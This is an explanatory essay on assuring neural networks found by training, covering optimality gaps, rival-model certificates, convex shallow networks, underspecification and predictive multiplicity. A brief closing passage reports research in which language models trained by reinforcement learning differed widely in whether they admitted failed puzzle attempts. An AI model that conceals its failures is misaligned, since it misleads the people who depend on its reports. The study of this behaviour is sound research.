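# Assurance of opaque AI systems: what can be verified about a model found by heuristic training

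## What training produces and what has to be checked

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in use contain a neural network, which is a long formula that turns an input, such as a photograph or a set of blood results, into an output, such as a label or a score. A computer program, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers in that formula by repeatedly adjusting them using example data. A large network has billions of these numbers. Assurance of such a system means justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can examine, that it meets a stated claim, such as missing no more than one tumour in a hundred on scans from a particular kind of hospital. That confidence is hard to establish because there is no general guarantee that the program will find the best numbers, and the numbers it does find are not in the form of rules that a person could check.

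### How training works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in draft guidance titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), defines a model as a mathematical construct that produces an inference or prediction from new input data. In a neural network the construct is a stack of layers. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of ways to certify neural networks, use a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and two outputs. Each hidden unit adds up the values from the layer before it, each multiplied by some number, and replaces a negative total with zero. (This replacement goes by the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit.) Written out in full, the network is:

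- z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = max(0, z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = max(0, −z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

An input of (1, 0) gives 1 and 1 in the first hidden layer, 4 and 1 in the second, and outputs of 4 and −9. If y₁ stands for "safe" and y₂ for "unsafe", the larger output determines the answer, which here is "safe". The twelve multipliers, one of which is zero, are the network's parameters.

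Training is the search for good parameters. Developers collect examples with known right answers and choose a loss, a number that measures the model's error on those examples. A common choice is the average squared difference between the output and the right answer. The search starts from random parameter values and then moves downhill. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, *Optimization*, give the rule for each step:

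wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ∇f(wₜ)

Here w is the list of parameters, f is the loss, and the gradient ∇f gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Subtracting the gradient times a small number η therefore moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

Computing the gradient over all the data at every step takes a lot of computation, so the program normally uses a small random batch of examples each time. This method is called *stochastic gradient descent*. The run ends when the loss stops falling, when results on data kept aside stop improving, or when the allotted computation is used up. Developers save the parameters at chosen moments, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. The customer eventually gets a checkpoint, and anyone who wants assurance has to examine it. Because the starting values and the order of the data are random, two runs of the same program on the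 same data set will usually produce different checkpoints.

### A search that can stop in the wrong place

The loss of most networks is non-convex, meaning that, unlike a bowl, it can have several separate low points. Different downhill paths can therefore end at different values. The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates this in its section *Optimization and Deep Learning* with a "network" of one parameter x and the loss x·cos(πx), for x between −1 and 2. The curve has a shallow low point near x = −0.27, where the loss is about −0.18, and a deep one near x = 1.09, where it is about −1.05. A ridge at x = 0.27 separates them.

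With a step size of 0.1, a search that starts at x = 0 moves to −0.10, −0.19, −0.24 and −0.26, and settles in the shallow low point. With the same rule and step size, a search that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.66, 0.89, 1.08 and 1.09, and settles in the deep one. The stretch of starting points that lead to a given low point is called its basin of attraction (Grosse, *CSC321 Lecture 7*). If the starting point is drawn evenly from the whole range and the steps are small, about 42% of runs settle in the shallow low point.

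With one parameter, a graph of the loss shows which low point is better. Nobody can draw that graph for a million parameters, so developers watch the training curve, a plot of the loss against the number of steps. The curve goes flat at either low point, because the slope there is zero and the steps shrink to nothing. Nothing in the record of the run that levelled off at −0.18 indicates that −1.05 was reachable. Most losses used in practice cannot fall below zero, so a run that reaches zero has found the lowest possible loss. But when the data contain noise or contradictions, the lowest reachable loss is above zero and usually unknown.

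A curve can also flatten where there is no low point. The textbook's example is the function tanh(x), whose slope at x = 4 is only about 0.0013, so a search starting there would barely move. *Training Under Challenge* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) gives other causes, including a bottleneck in one block of the network and the limits of a particular optimiser and its schedule. Its remedy is an optimality certificate, which at its simplest is another model of the same kind with a lower loss.

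Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often training ends in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. They generated the target values with a small network, so that a solution with zero loss had to exist, and then trained a second network of the same size from 1,000 random starts. The share of runs that ended in a worse minimum was 0.3% with six neurons, 34.6% with ten and 94% with twenty. Adding neurons to the trained network greatly reduced this share. For a target of 19 neurons, one extra neuron cut it from 93.4% to 49.1%, and with two or more extra neurons they found no bad minima in any network of up to twenty neurons.

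Networks in commercial use often have far more spare capacity than that, which may be part of why the old fear of local minima has faded. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) noted in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* that plain stochastic gradient descent reached negligible training error on complex tasks. However, Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024) proved in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* that the probability of missing the lowest loss approaches one as ReLU networks grow wider and deeper, and that this holds for the popular optimisers too. Their argument relies on neurons that output zero for every training example from the start. These neurons have no gradient, so training never changes them, and a network that used them could reach a lower loss.

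The two findings can be reconciled. The introductory version of the theorem assumes that no network in the class fits the data perfectly, and Do and colleagues stress that training may still end close to the optimum. So a developer should expect training to miss the lowest loss, though often this won't matter. Whether it matters depends on the size of the shortfall, called the optimality gap, which cannot be determined from a flat loss curve.

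### Parameters that anyone can read and nobody can review

The toy network above has a defect: "unsafe" can never score higher than the alternative, whatever the input, because the first output is never negative and the second is never positive. The defect comes from how the parameters combine, so it can't be found by looking at any one of them. With twelve parameters, a careful reader can work it out in a minute or two, but with twelve million, reading the parameters is no longer practical. These models are opaque in the sense that anyone who has the file can print every number in it, but still has no statement of what the model does that a reviewer could check line by line.

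Conventional safety software permits such a review. An engineer checking a braking controller starts from a written requirement, finds the lines of code that implement it, reads them and tests each branch. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also describe tools that either prove that a program satisfies a precise specification or return a counter-example. Learned models have requirements as well. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) gives the example of a classifier for British road signs, whose requirements come from those of the self-driving car that uses it. But developers turn those requirements into a data set and an error function, and a search then sets the model's parameters. No line in the result corresponds to "stop at a red light". Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard image in which changing one pixel to green changed the network's answer from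 red light to green light, and it's hard to see how anyone could have found that by reading the parameters.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks*, Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2024) attribute the traditional distrust of neural networks in energy, healthcare and finance partly to their lack of interpretability and partly to the random, non-convex search used to train them. These problems are separate, because a guarantee that training had reached the lowest possible loss would not make the parameters any easier to interpret.

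### Four questions

Nobody can review the model directly, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. What counts as good evidence depends on which of four questions it is meant to answer.

1. Did training solve the problem that the developers gave it?
2. Does the solution hold on new data?
3. Was it the right problem?
4. Does the model decide for acceptable reasons?

These questions can have very different answers, but people often confuse them because a single accuracy figure seems to answer them all. Suppose a firm wants to find train wheels that are about to crack. It collects 200,000 photographs from railway depots, labels each wheel by whether the depot withdrew it or kept it, and trains a network. The training loss is provably close to the lowest possible, and the network agrees with the depots on 98% of 20,000 photographs taken the following month. The first two questions therefore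 have good answers.

The depots, however, withdrew nearly all of those wheels for worn tread and hardly any for cracks. The network therefore predicts withdrawals well, although that was not its intended task. It does so by responding to the chalk cross that inspectors draw on a wheel before they photograph it for withdrawal. The cross is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the development data for a reason that will not hold in use. At a depot where inspectors don't chalk the wheels, the network would pass every wheel.

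Fixing one fault would not fix the other. If the firm relabelled every wheel using ultrasonic crack measurements, chalk could still be a useful clue, because inspectors mark the wheels they are worried about. If it wiped off the chalk but kept the labels, the network would learn to detect worn tread. More testing of the same kind would reveal neither fault, because the new photographs would be labelled the same way and show the same chalk marks.

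The first two questions can also have different answers. Dive into Deep Learning adds a ripple to its curve to imitate the loss on a small sample of data. The sample loss is then lowest near x = 1.0, while the loss for the whole population is still lowest near x = 1.1, so a perfect search on the sample would return the wrong x. Yeganegi and colleagues make the same distinction. Their certificates concern the loss on a fixed data set, and a claim about deployment needs separate evidence.

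### Verification, validation and assurance

Part of this division matches the engineering distinction between verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it meets the need the specification was supposed to capture. If the wheel contract called for 95% agreement with depot decisions on later photographs, the network passes verification but fails validation. Checking the network's reasons is part of verification only if the specification covers them, for example by forbidding reliance on inspectors' marks, but few people think to list every bad reason in advance.

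"Validation" has different meanings in machine learning and software engineering. Ashmore and colleagues note that model developers use it for the frequent evaluation of a model during training, which the development team does itself to tune the process. In software engineering, it means an independent assessment of whether the system meets the needs of its intended users. A developer who reports that a model "has been validated" may mean only that the team evaluated it during training. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), device validation in the FDA's sense means confirming that a product can consistently fulfil the requirements for a specific intended use. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, reports that the FDA wants applicants to use the word only as the device regulations do, and not for data curation or model training. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's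 draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) also lists verification and validation as a separate step, after model building and tuning.

Assurance is wider than either, since it includes convincing someone else. A test result that the developer keeps private may be excellent verification without giving anyone outside the firm assurance. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), in *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022), describes assurance as building justified trust by evaluating AI systems reliably and then communicating the results. Ashmore and colleagues use the term for the evidence that supports a safety argument. In some industries, that argument takes the form of an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a top-level claim.

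### What each party needs to know

The people outside the firm want different things. *User needs for AI assurance* (CDEI, 2021) sets out many of their needs. Developers have to make sure their work is compliant and responsible, and then show this to everyone else. Executives who buy a system need to know whether it meets minimum standards, what risks come with it, and sometimes whether to adopt it at all. The railway that buys the wheel model might benefit most from knowing which depots the photographs came from and whether its own depots resemble them.

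A person affected by a decision needs enough information to exercise their rights. *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (CDEI, 2021) gives the example of a job applicant whose CV an AI tool has sifted. The tool's average accuracy is of little use to her, because she wants to know whether it treated her own application properly. The question about reasons therefore probably matters more to her than to anyone else on the list.

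Regulators have to test and confirm compliance with their rules, often across many products that they did not design. The FDA's draft guidance indicates what one regulator wants to see, with sections on risk assessment, data management, model development, validation, monitoring after release and cybersecurity. Insurers, which the CDEI's list leaves out, have to estimate how often the system will fail and what each failure will cost. They also have to consider whether failures will happen together, because a thousand depots running one checkpoint share every defect in it, whereas human inspectors make at least some of their mistakes independently.

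Most of these parties cannot find the answers alone. *The need for effective AI assurance* (CDEI, 2021) observed that those who must check a system often lack information about it or the specialist knowledge to judge it. The parties also disagree about who is responsible for the result. Developers may say that they supply a tool and the customer is responsible for using it correctly, while the executives who buy it may say that the developer was responsible for making it work. At the time, the CDEI thought that both might be responsible and that regulators had not yet given the guidance needed to settle the question. In the wheel case, the dispute would be mainly about the labels, which the depots produced and the developer chose to use.

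## Whether training found a good solution

The optimality gap measures how far training fell short of solving the developers' problem. It equals J − J*, where J is the checkpoint's loss on a fixed data set and J* is the lowest loss that any model of the same class could reach on those data. Anyone with the checkpoint and the data can compute J, but J* is usually unknown, so an auditor can usually only bound the gap. Lower bounds, which prove that training fell short by at least a certain amount, are much easier to get than upper bounds, which prove that it fell short by no more than a certain amount.

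### Small gradients and large gaps

The size of the gradient, called its norm, measures only how much the next small training step could improve the objective. Developers often take a small norm as a sign that training has finished.

Yeganegi and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the gradient is tiny and the gap is large. The model multiplies K weights together, and the product should equal 1:

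J = ½(w₁ × w₂ × … × w_K − 1)²

Suppose ten weights all start at 0.1. Their product is almost zero, so the loss is about 0.5, while the lowest possible loss is zero. The slope with respect to any one weight contains the product of the other nine, which is one billionth. By the paper's formula, gradient descent with a step size of one would need more than 12 million steps to raise the weights to 0.2. Until then, the training curve would stay flat at 0.5.

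A small gradient does imply a small gap for some functions, such as those that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least 2μ(J − J*) for some positive number μ. If μ were 0.1 and the gradient norm 0.01, the gap could be at most 0.0005. But the developer has to know μ to calculate this limit, and can rarely know it for a deep network. In the example with ten weights, μ could be no larger than 10⁻¹⁷ at the starting point, which is too small for the condition to be useful there.

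### Proving a gap with a rival model

*Training Under Challenge* compares the checkpoint with other complete models instead of examining the gradient. The auditor first specifies the class of models, the data and the loss. The definition of the class has to cover everything that affects the output, including numerical precision, because a competing model with extra layers or finer arithmetic would show only that a different class can do better. The loss has to be specified just as fully. For example, developers often train on randomly altered copies of their data, so the audit has to state whether its loss includes them.

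Next, the auditor declares a set of procedures for building rival models and a computing budget for each procedure. Every procedure must return a complete model from the class. The auditor runs each rival from the original inputs and computes the same loss as before.

Suppose the checkpoint has a loss of 0.40 and one rival has a loss of 0.31. The rival belongs to the class, so the lowest loss in the class can't be above 0.31, and the gap is therefore at least 0.40 − 0.31 = 0.09. In general, if B is the rival's loss:

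J − J* ≥ J − B

This argument doesn't depend on how anyone found the rival. Someone who distrusts the auditor can take the rival's file and the data, recompute the two losses, and confirm the result, which makes it good evidence for outsiders. But the result shows only that the true gap is at least 0.09. The gap could be as large as 0.40 if some model in the class fits the data perfectly.

Rival solutions can come from many procedures. The simplest freezes all but the last layer of the network and finds the best possible last layer. For a squared loss, this is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact answer. If this alone lowers the loss from 0.40 to 0.31, the earlier layers already contained useful information that the last layer was not using. Other procedures refit a block in the middle of the network, restart the search, or give some inner layers their own targets. Such targets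 can help greatly because they break a long chain of dependent weights into short problems. In the example with ten weights, a target of 1 for each weight solves the problem in ten updates, although choosing those targets requires knowing the answer.

Improvement in one part of the network doesn't by itself show that training found a good solution, because changing an early layer alters the inputs of every later one. Finding a separate solution for each batch of data doesn't show this either, because there may be no single solution that fits them all. For example, a model that outputs a constant can fit a label of 1 or a label of −1 perfectly, but no single constant fits both.

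With an earlier method from the same group, an auditor can build a comparison network using little computation. *Data-Aware Training Quality Monitoring and Certification for Reliable Deep Learning* (Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2024) calls the results "YES training bounds". At each layer, the simplest version uses least squares to find the weights that bring the layer's input as close as possible to the final answers. It then applies the activation function, such as ReLU, and passes the result to the next layer. This produces a complete network without gradient descent, and proper training should reach a lower loss than this network does. More elaborate versions use the outputs of inner layers from the run in progress as intermediate targets, so these bounds change as training proceeds.

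A display then shows red while the training loss is above the simplest bound, yellow when it is below that bound but not the best one, and green when it is below them all. In tests on five-layer networks that removed noise from artificial signals, the loss levelled off in the yellow region in two cases, even though a better model was already available. One case used a batch size of 500 and the other a learning rate of 0.0001.

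The 2026 version uses the same colours but builds more kinds of rival. Yeganegi and colleagues tried it on a network that removes noise from photographs, which they trained at five levels of numerical precision with three random starts each. Low precision makes a model smaller but harder to train. At the two highest levels, the challenges reduced the loss by a median of about 0.003%. With weights of four, two and one bits, the median reductions were 38.5%, 10.8% and 23.9%. Adopting the better models also improved the quality of held-out images in all nine low-precision runs, so in this case the gap made a practical difference.

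They then resumed training in several ways from identical saved states, with five random starts at each low precision. With four-bit weights, the same amount of extra ordinary training brought all five runs up to standard, so those runs had stopped too early. With two-bit weights, it brought only one of the five up to standard, while alternating between training the last layer and the rest of the network succeeded for all five. With one-bit weights, no method matched even the fixed reference model. These comparisons would help a developer decide whether to keep training, change the method or choose a different model, which may be the best practical argument for the approach.

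The audit's challenges and repairs took 0.60 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 0.54 hours for the standard training runs. Yeganegi and colleagues suggest running the challenges that need little compute routinely and saving the more demanding ones for important checkpoints. At the ratio in this study, an exhaustive audit of a large commercial model would take about as much compute as training it.

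### What a pass is worth

If no rival beats the checkpoint, the checkpoint may be close to the best model in its class, or the challenges may be weak. A suite of only tiny changes to the last layer would pass almost any checkpoint. The 2024 paper treated the green region as a sign of effective and possibly optimal training. *Training Under Challenge* takes green to mean only that the checkpoint passed a named suite within a stated tolerance and budget.

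The later paper proves that this caution is necessary. Its example is a network with two hidden ReLU units and a data set of, say, four examples. The first unit is active on the first three examples and outputs zero on the fourth. The second is a dead unit, like those behind Do and colleagues' theorem, and outputs zero on all four. A perfect model exists in this class, because one unit could handle the first three examples and the other the fourth. Training keeps improving the first unit forever, but the second unit's output stays at zero.

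At each stage of this process, the auditor computes the best possible last layer for the current hidden units. The rival model with this layer has a lower loss than the checkpoint, training later matches that loss, and the auditor computes a new rival. This can go on indefinitely. If the fourth example has a target of 2, the loss approaches 0.5 and never goes below it, although the lowest possible loss is zero. From the outside, this still looks like steady progress towards the optimum, because the auditor solves each challenge exactly and training meets it every time. No number of these challenges would reveal the problem, but one that restarted the dead unit might.

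What the suite lacks is coverage, a guarantee that the challenges will expose any large gap. One form of guarantee is that the best challenge always removes at least some fraction c of the gap. If the best challenge improves the loss by an amount I, then:

J − J* ≤ I / c

If c is 0.1 and the best improvement is 0.002, the gap is at most 0.02. If c could be zero, there is no bound, however many challenges the checkpoint passes. (When the auditor solves the challenges only approximately, the solver's error has to be added to I.)

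For a squared loss, Yeganegi and colleagues calculate the coverage from the checkpoint's errors. For a network with ten outputs and an audit with 24 images, the errors form a list of 240 numbers, or a point in a space with 240 directions. Each challenge provably reduces the error in some of those directions. If the suite missed a direction, a checkpoint could have all its error there and still pass.

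The test used a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, trained to copy the outputs of another network of the same class, so the lowest possible loss was known to be zero. Eight challenges covered all 240 directions at each of five checkpoints, and the bounds were between 1.74 and 3.02 times the true gap. At the last checkpoint, the best challenge reduced the loss by 0.635 and the coverage was 0.109, which gives a bound of about 5.8, compared with a true gap of 2.96.

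These bounds use the coverage of the errors the checkpoint actually made. A bound that holds for any pattern of errors has to use the least-covered direction, and it was between 480 and 6,449 times the true gap. So a suite that covers every direction can still give a very loose bound of this kind if it covers some of them only weakly.

A study of handwritten digits shows how much the choice of challenges matters. The network's inner layers were frozen, and the audit covered only the last layer, with 65 parameters and 256 images. One suite, which the paper calls native, split the parameters into eight groups and refitted each group. The other, a designed suite, used twelve sets of directions that Yeganegi and colleagues chose to strengthen the weakest coverage. With the designed suite, the median bound was 4.78 times the true gap and the worst was 6.06 times. With the native suite, the bound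 was about 21,000 times the gap. Both suites tested the same layer of the same network, so a buyer could have learned very little about the strength of the challenges from their number.

These results don't show that the method can give a useful upper bound for a whole deep network whose optimum is unknown. In the ResNet experiment, the lowest possible loss was zero, so the gap was the checkpoint's loss, which can be computed without a certificate. In the digits study, least squares gives the best last layer exactly. These were sensible choices for a test, because checking a bound requires a known answer.

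When the lowest loss is unknown, the paper's most general coverage theorem bounds the checkpoint's entire loss rather than the gap between that loss and the lowest one, so the bound is never smaller than the loss. A sharper theorem bounds the gap, but it requires a condition on how the errors left at the optimum relate to the checkpoint's predictions. Linear least squares always satisfies this condition, but for a deep network someone would have to establish it separately.

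An auditor can also put an upper bound on the gap by proving a floor on the loss of every model in the class. If the checkpoint has a loss of 0.40, the best rival has 0.31 and the proven floor is 0.29, the gap is between 0.09 and 0.11. Yeganegi and colleagues did this for a small ReLU network added to a frozen one. In 36 random examples with two-dimensional features, the median relative difference between the floor and the best rival was less than 0.01%. Floors this tight are available only for small or specially structured problems. Where no proof is possible, an auditor can estimate how often a suite misses a gap by running it on checkpoints known to have one, although the estimate is unreliable if the same checkpoints were used to choose the suite.

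All of this evidence comes from preprints by the group that devised the method, and it covers only controlled problems much smaller than a commercial system. One of the group's three researchers, Mojtaba Soltanalian, founded AI-Certified.org, which according to the paper did not fund the work. Anyone can recompute the lower bounds from the files, so his interest matters less for them than for the judgement that a particular suite is strong enough.

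### Choosing a model that training can solve

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a model whose training provably reaches the lowest loss. If the loss is convex, training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one, and a good solver can also report how close its solution is to the optimum. Pallage and Lesage-Landry build on a 2020 result by Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen, who showed that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer is equivalent to solving a convex problem.

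The reason is that a hidden ReLU unit is on for some training examples and off for the others. Once that on-off pattern is fixed, the unit's output depends linearly on its weights. A data set allows only a finite number of patterns, so the convex problem can include a separate linear piece for each pattern and fit them all together, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero. The number of patterns can grow very quickly with the size of the problem, so listing them all is practical only in some cases.

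Pallage and Lesage-Landry propose these shallow convex networks for critical sectors, particularly energy. Their main application is the virtual power plant, in which an operator coordinates many small energy resources as if they were one plant. The operator needs hourly forecasts of the energy used by non-residential buildings. Each building needs its own model, so there may be thousands to train and check. Many firms in the sector lack the computing infrastructure to do this with ordinary networks. Convex training has fewer settings to tune and depends much less on chance.

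It can also enforce physical limits on the network's outputs during training, such as a maximum rate of change, if those limits are convex. Their version also minimises the expected loss under the worst data distribution within a set distance of the training data. This is meant to protect the forecasts from faulty meters and other sources of corrupted readings.

A convex model with one hidden layer can't build up features in stages as deep networks do, which is a large part of why deep networks do so well on images and language. In principle, one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough, but the width required may be enormous. Giving up depth may matter little for forecasting a building's consumption, but it would probably matter a lot for reading scans or driving a car.

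A proof of optimality also applies only within a class of models. Suppose a shallow network has a loss of 0.30, provably the lowest for its class, and a deep network has a loss of 0.20, with an unknown gap to the lowest loss for its own class. The deep network still fits the data better. The proof shows that further training would not help the shallow network, which is useful for planning and maintenance, but a customer who cares about accuracy might reasonably prefer the deep one.

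Some proofs cover deeper networks. Yeganegi and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Shunta Akiyama that a particular method of training one block at a time reaches the global optimum for networks with several fully connected layers. The proof requires a squared loss, hidden layers of equal width, a condition on the training data, and an activation function whose slope is always above some positive number. The last requirement rules out ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative inputs. A developer whose problem and method meet all the assumptions doesn't need a challenge suite, but the guarantee doesn't cover a checkpoint produced by another procedure.

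### How much the gap matters

A customer cares about the risk in use, meaning the average error on the intended task. *Training Under Challenge* connects this risk to the training loss with an inequality that has three ingredients:

- **Challenge strength, ε_S:** how far the best rival's loss could be above the lowest possible loss
- **Tracking error, ε_T:** how far the checkpoint's loss is above that rival's
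- **Mismatch, ε_G:** the largest difference between the training objective and the task risk, for any model in the class

(By this definition, a smaller ε_S means a stronger challenge.) The excess task risk, which is how much worse the checkpoint does than the best model in the class, is then at most:

ε_S + ε_T + 2ε_G

The sum of the first two terms bounds the optimality gap. The mismatch counts twice because it can make the checkpoint look better, and the best model look worse, than it is. With a challenge strength of 0.02, a tracking error of 0.01 and a mismatch of 0.05, the bound is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.13. Perfect training would remove only 0.03 of this. The remaining 0.10 comes from the mismatch, which the developer can reduce only by changing the data, the labels or the loss.

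So global optimality is not enough to justify trusting a model. In the wheel example, the optimality gap was tiny and nearly all the risk came from the mismatch, because the labels did not record cracks. A small excess risk wouldn't be enough either, because excess risk compares the checkpoint only with other models in its class. If the best model in the class misses a third of the cracks, a checkpoint that comes close to it is still unfit for use.

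Global optimality isn't necessary either. If a buyer needs an error rate below 5%, and a properly designed test puts the checkpoint's error rate below 2%, the buyer has no reason to reject it just because another model has a lower training loss. Further training can even do harm. In 2024 experiments by Yeganegi and colleagues, one network kept training after it entered the green region, and its loss on test data began to rise after about 2,000 passes through the data.

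The inequality is hard to use for large networks because the mismatch has to cover every model in the class at once. A network with enough spare capacity can fit any labels, even randomly shuffled ones. Its class therefore includes models that have almost no training loss but would be useless in practice, and the mismatch for the whole class is likely to be far above 0.05. The bound would still be correct, but too large to be useful. Testing the checkpoint directly on new data avoids this problem because it estimates the risk of only one model.

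Evidence about the gap therefore has a smaller role than the word "optimal" suggests. It can refute a developer's claim that nothing better was achievable with the same model and data, and it can help explain why a model performs badly. It can't establish that the model is safe, and it gives no information about the output for any particular input. Even a gap of zero may not determine which model the customer gets, because a network with spare capacity can reach the same lowest loss with many different sets of parameters, and these may produce different outputs on new data.

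## Why equally accurate models can behave differently

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. These models may still behave differently in conditions that the held-out data don't cover. Which model the customer gets then depends on details that nobody chose for their effect on behaviour, such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

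*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) is the standard account of this problem. One of its examples is an epidemic forecast with two unknown parameters, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, and the early case counts determine only that difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give a rate of 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well. But about 30% of the population is ill at the peak under the first pair, and less than 5% under the second. The forecast depends on the value of D from which the search started, and more training on the same data would not help.

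Underspecification differs from the fault in the wheel example. Chalk crosses did predict the depots' decisions, so nearly every network trained on those photographs would learn to use them. D'Amour and colleagues call such a fault a structural failure, because a model must use the bad feature to get the best held-out score. Retraining reveals underspecification as disagreement between models, but it can't reveal a defect that all the models share.

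### How far two accurate models can disagree

Models can also disagree on data similar to their training data. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for problems in which models with nearly equal performance make different predictions for some of the same individuals.

Suppose two classifiers each answer yes or no in 1,000 cases, and each makes 50 errors, so both are 95% accurate. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. They never disagree if they make the same 50 errors, and they disagree in 100 cases, or 10%, if their errors don't overlap. More generally, Marx and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate can't exceed twice the first model's error rate, plus ε, where ε is how much higher the second model's error rate may be. This limit is higher for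 less accurate models.

Ambiguity and discrepancy measure how much models of similar accuracy disagree. Both compare a baseline, the model the developer would normally deploy, with every competitor whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of cases in which at least one competitor gives a different answer from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single competitor.

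Their small example has 100 cases in four groups of 25. The right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two features is present. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three of the groups right. Four such classifiers do equally well:

| Features present | Right answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | no | no | yes |
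| Second only | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| First only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Both | no | yes | no | no | no |

Each classifier is 75% accurate, and any two of them disagree in 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because in every group at least one competitor disagrees with the baseline, whichever classifier is the baseline.

Marx and colleagues then measured multiplicity in eight US criminal justice data sets, most of them about rearrest. For linear classifiers they could do this without sampling models. To compute ambiguity, they searched for the most accurate classifier that reversed the prediction for a given person, and counted that person if the classifier's accuracy was within ε of the baseline's. On data about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, the discrepancy was 17% and the ambiguity 44% with ε set to one percentage point.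 The baseline provably had the lowest training error in its class, so the conflict did not arise because training had missed a classifier with lower error.

They also tried a method that needs less computation. They fit 1,100 models with different settings and counted the conflicts among the good ones, which gave an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. Retraining can therefore reveal multiplicity, but failing to find it this way is weak evidence that none exists. Retraining is usually the only method available for deep networks, because the exact calculation is infeasible for them.

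### What stress tests found

D'Amour and colleagues retrained several systems on the same training data, changing only a seed or some other small choice. They checked that the resulting models had similar held-out scores, then ran stress tests, evaluations designed to probe a particular requirement. A stress test may compare subgroups, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or alter a single input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

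| System | Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 image classifier | 50, differing only in seed | 75.9% correct (± 0.1) | 19.7% correct (± 2.4) on heavily pixelated images |
| BiT, a larger image classifier | 30, differing in the last stage of training | 86.2% correct (± 0.1) | 46.2% correct (± 1.9) on images with altered contrast |
| BERT language model, sentence similarity | 100, differing only in seeds | Correlation with human scores of 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender statistics of 0.3 to 0.7 |
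| BERT language model, pronouns | 100, differing only in seeds | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with gender statistics of 0.26 to 0.51 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. In both image classifiers, the spread between models was about twenty times larger on the stress test than on the ordinary one. Other stress tests produced much less spread. With changed brightness, for example, the standard deviation for ResNet-50 was only 0.3 points. Models with similar average accuracy can also disagree on many individual images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation for ResNet-50 was 0.2 points, yet pairs of these models disagreed on about half the images on average.

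The gender test for sentence similarity compares how similar a model rates "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". D'Amour and colleagues compared the difference between the two scores for each profession with the share of women who work in it. The differences matched the employment statistics closely in some models and only loosely in others, and the closeness of the match had hardly any relation to a model's accuracy. A developer who picked the most accurate model would therefore learn very little about how much it relies on gender.

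The evidence from medical models varies in strength. Ten models for detecting eye disease differed only in the random start of their last training stage, yet their scores varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on familiar ones. Two of them estimated risk almost equally well for the four camera types in the training data but behaved quite differently on the fifth. Among ten models that classify skin conditions, accuracy also seemed to vary within some skin types, but chance could explain most of this variation. Only one of the four skin types tested showed fairly clear signs of a systematic difference. In a system that predicts kidney injury, changing the recorded time of day and removing some laboratory tests altered many decisions. Two models that differed only in random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times.

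### Seeds and language models

Later studies of language models found mixed results. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of models built for research, to give ten seeds at each of five sizes. It found that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from five of those seeds at each size. Early in training, the models' predictions diverged across seeds even as all the models improved. The larger models' predictions later became more alike, but those of the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. The models agreed well on common words and poorly on rare ones, so an average over ordinary text may hide differences on unusual content.

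Models trained in the same way can differ much more in behaviour that training doesn't reward than in behaviour that it does. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. A program rewarded correct solutions but ignored whether the models reported failed attempts, which they had already learned to do. Across 20 retrainings of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failures that the model acknowledged ranged from 26% to 90%.

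In one experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed only how the software divided each batch of examples, which leaves the mathematics the same but affects how numbers are rounded. Across six such settings, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating a run with the same settings gave an identical result all five times.

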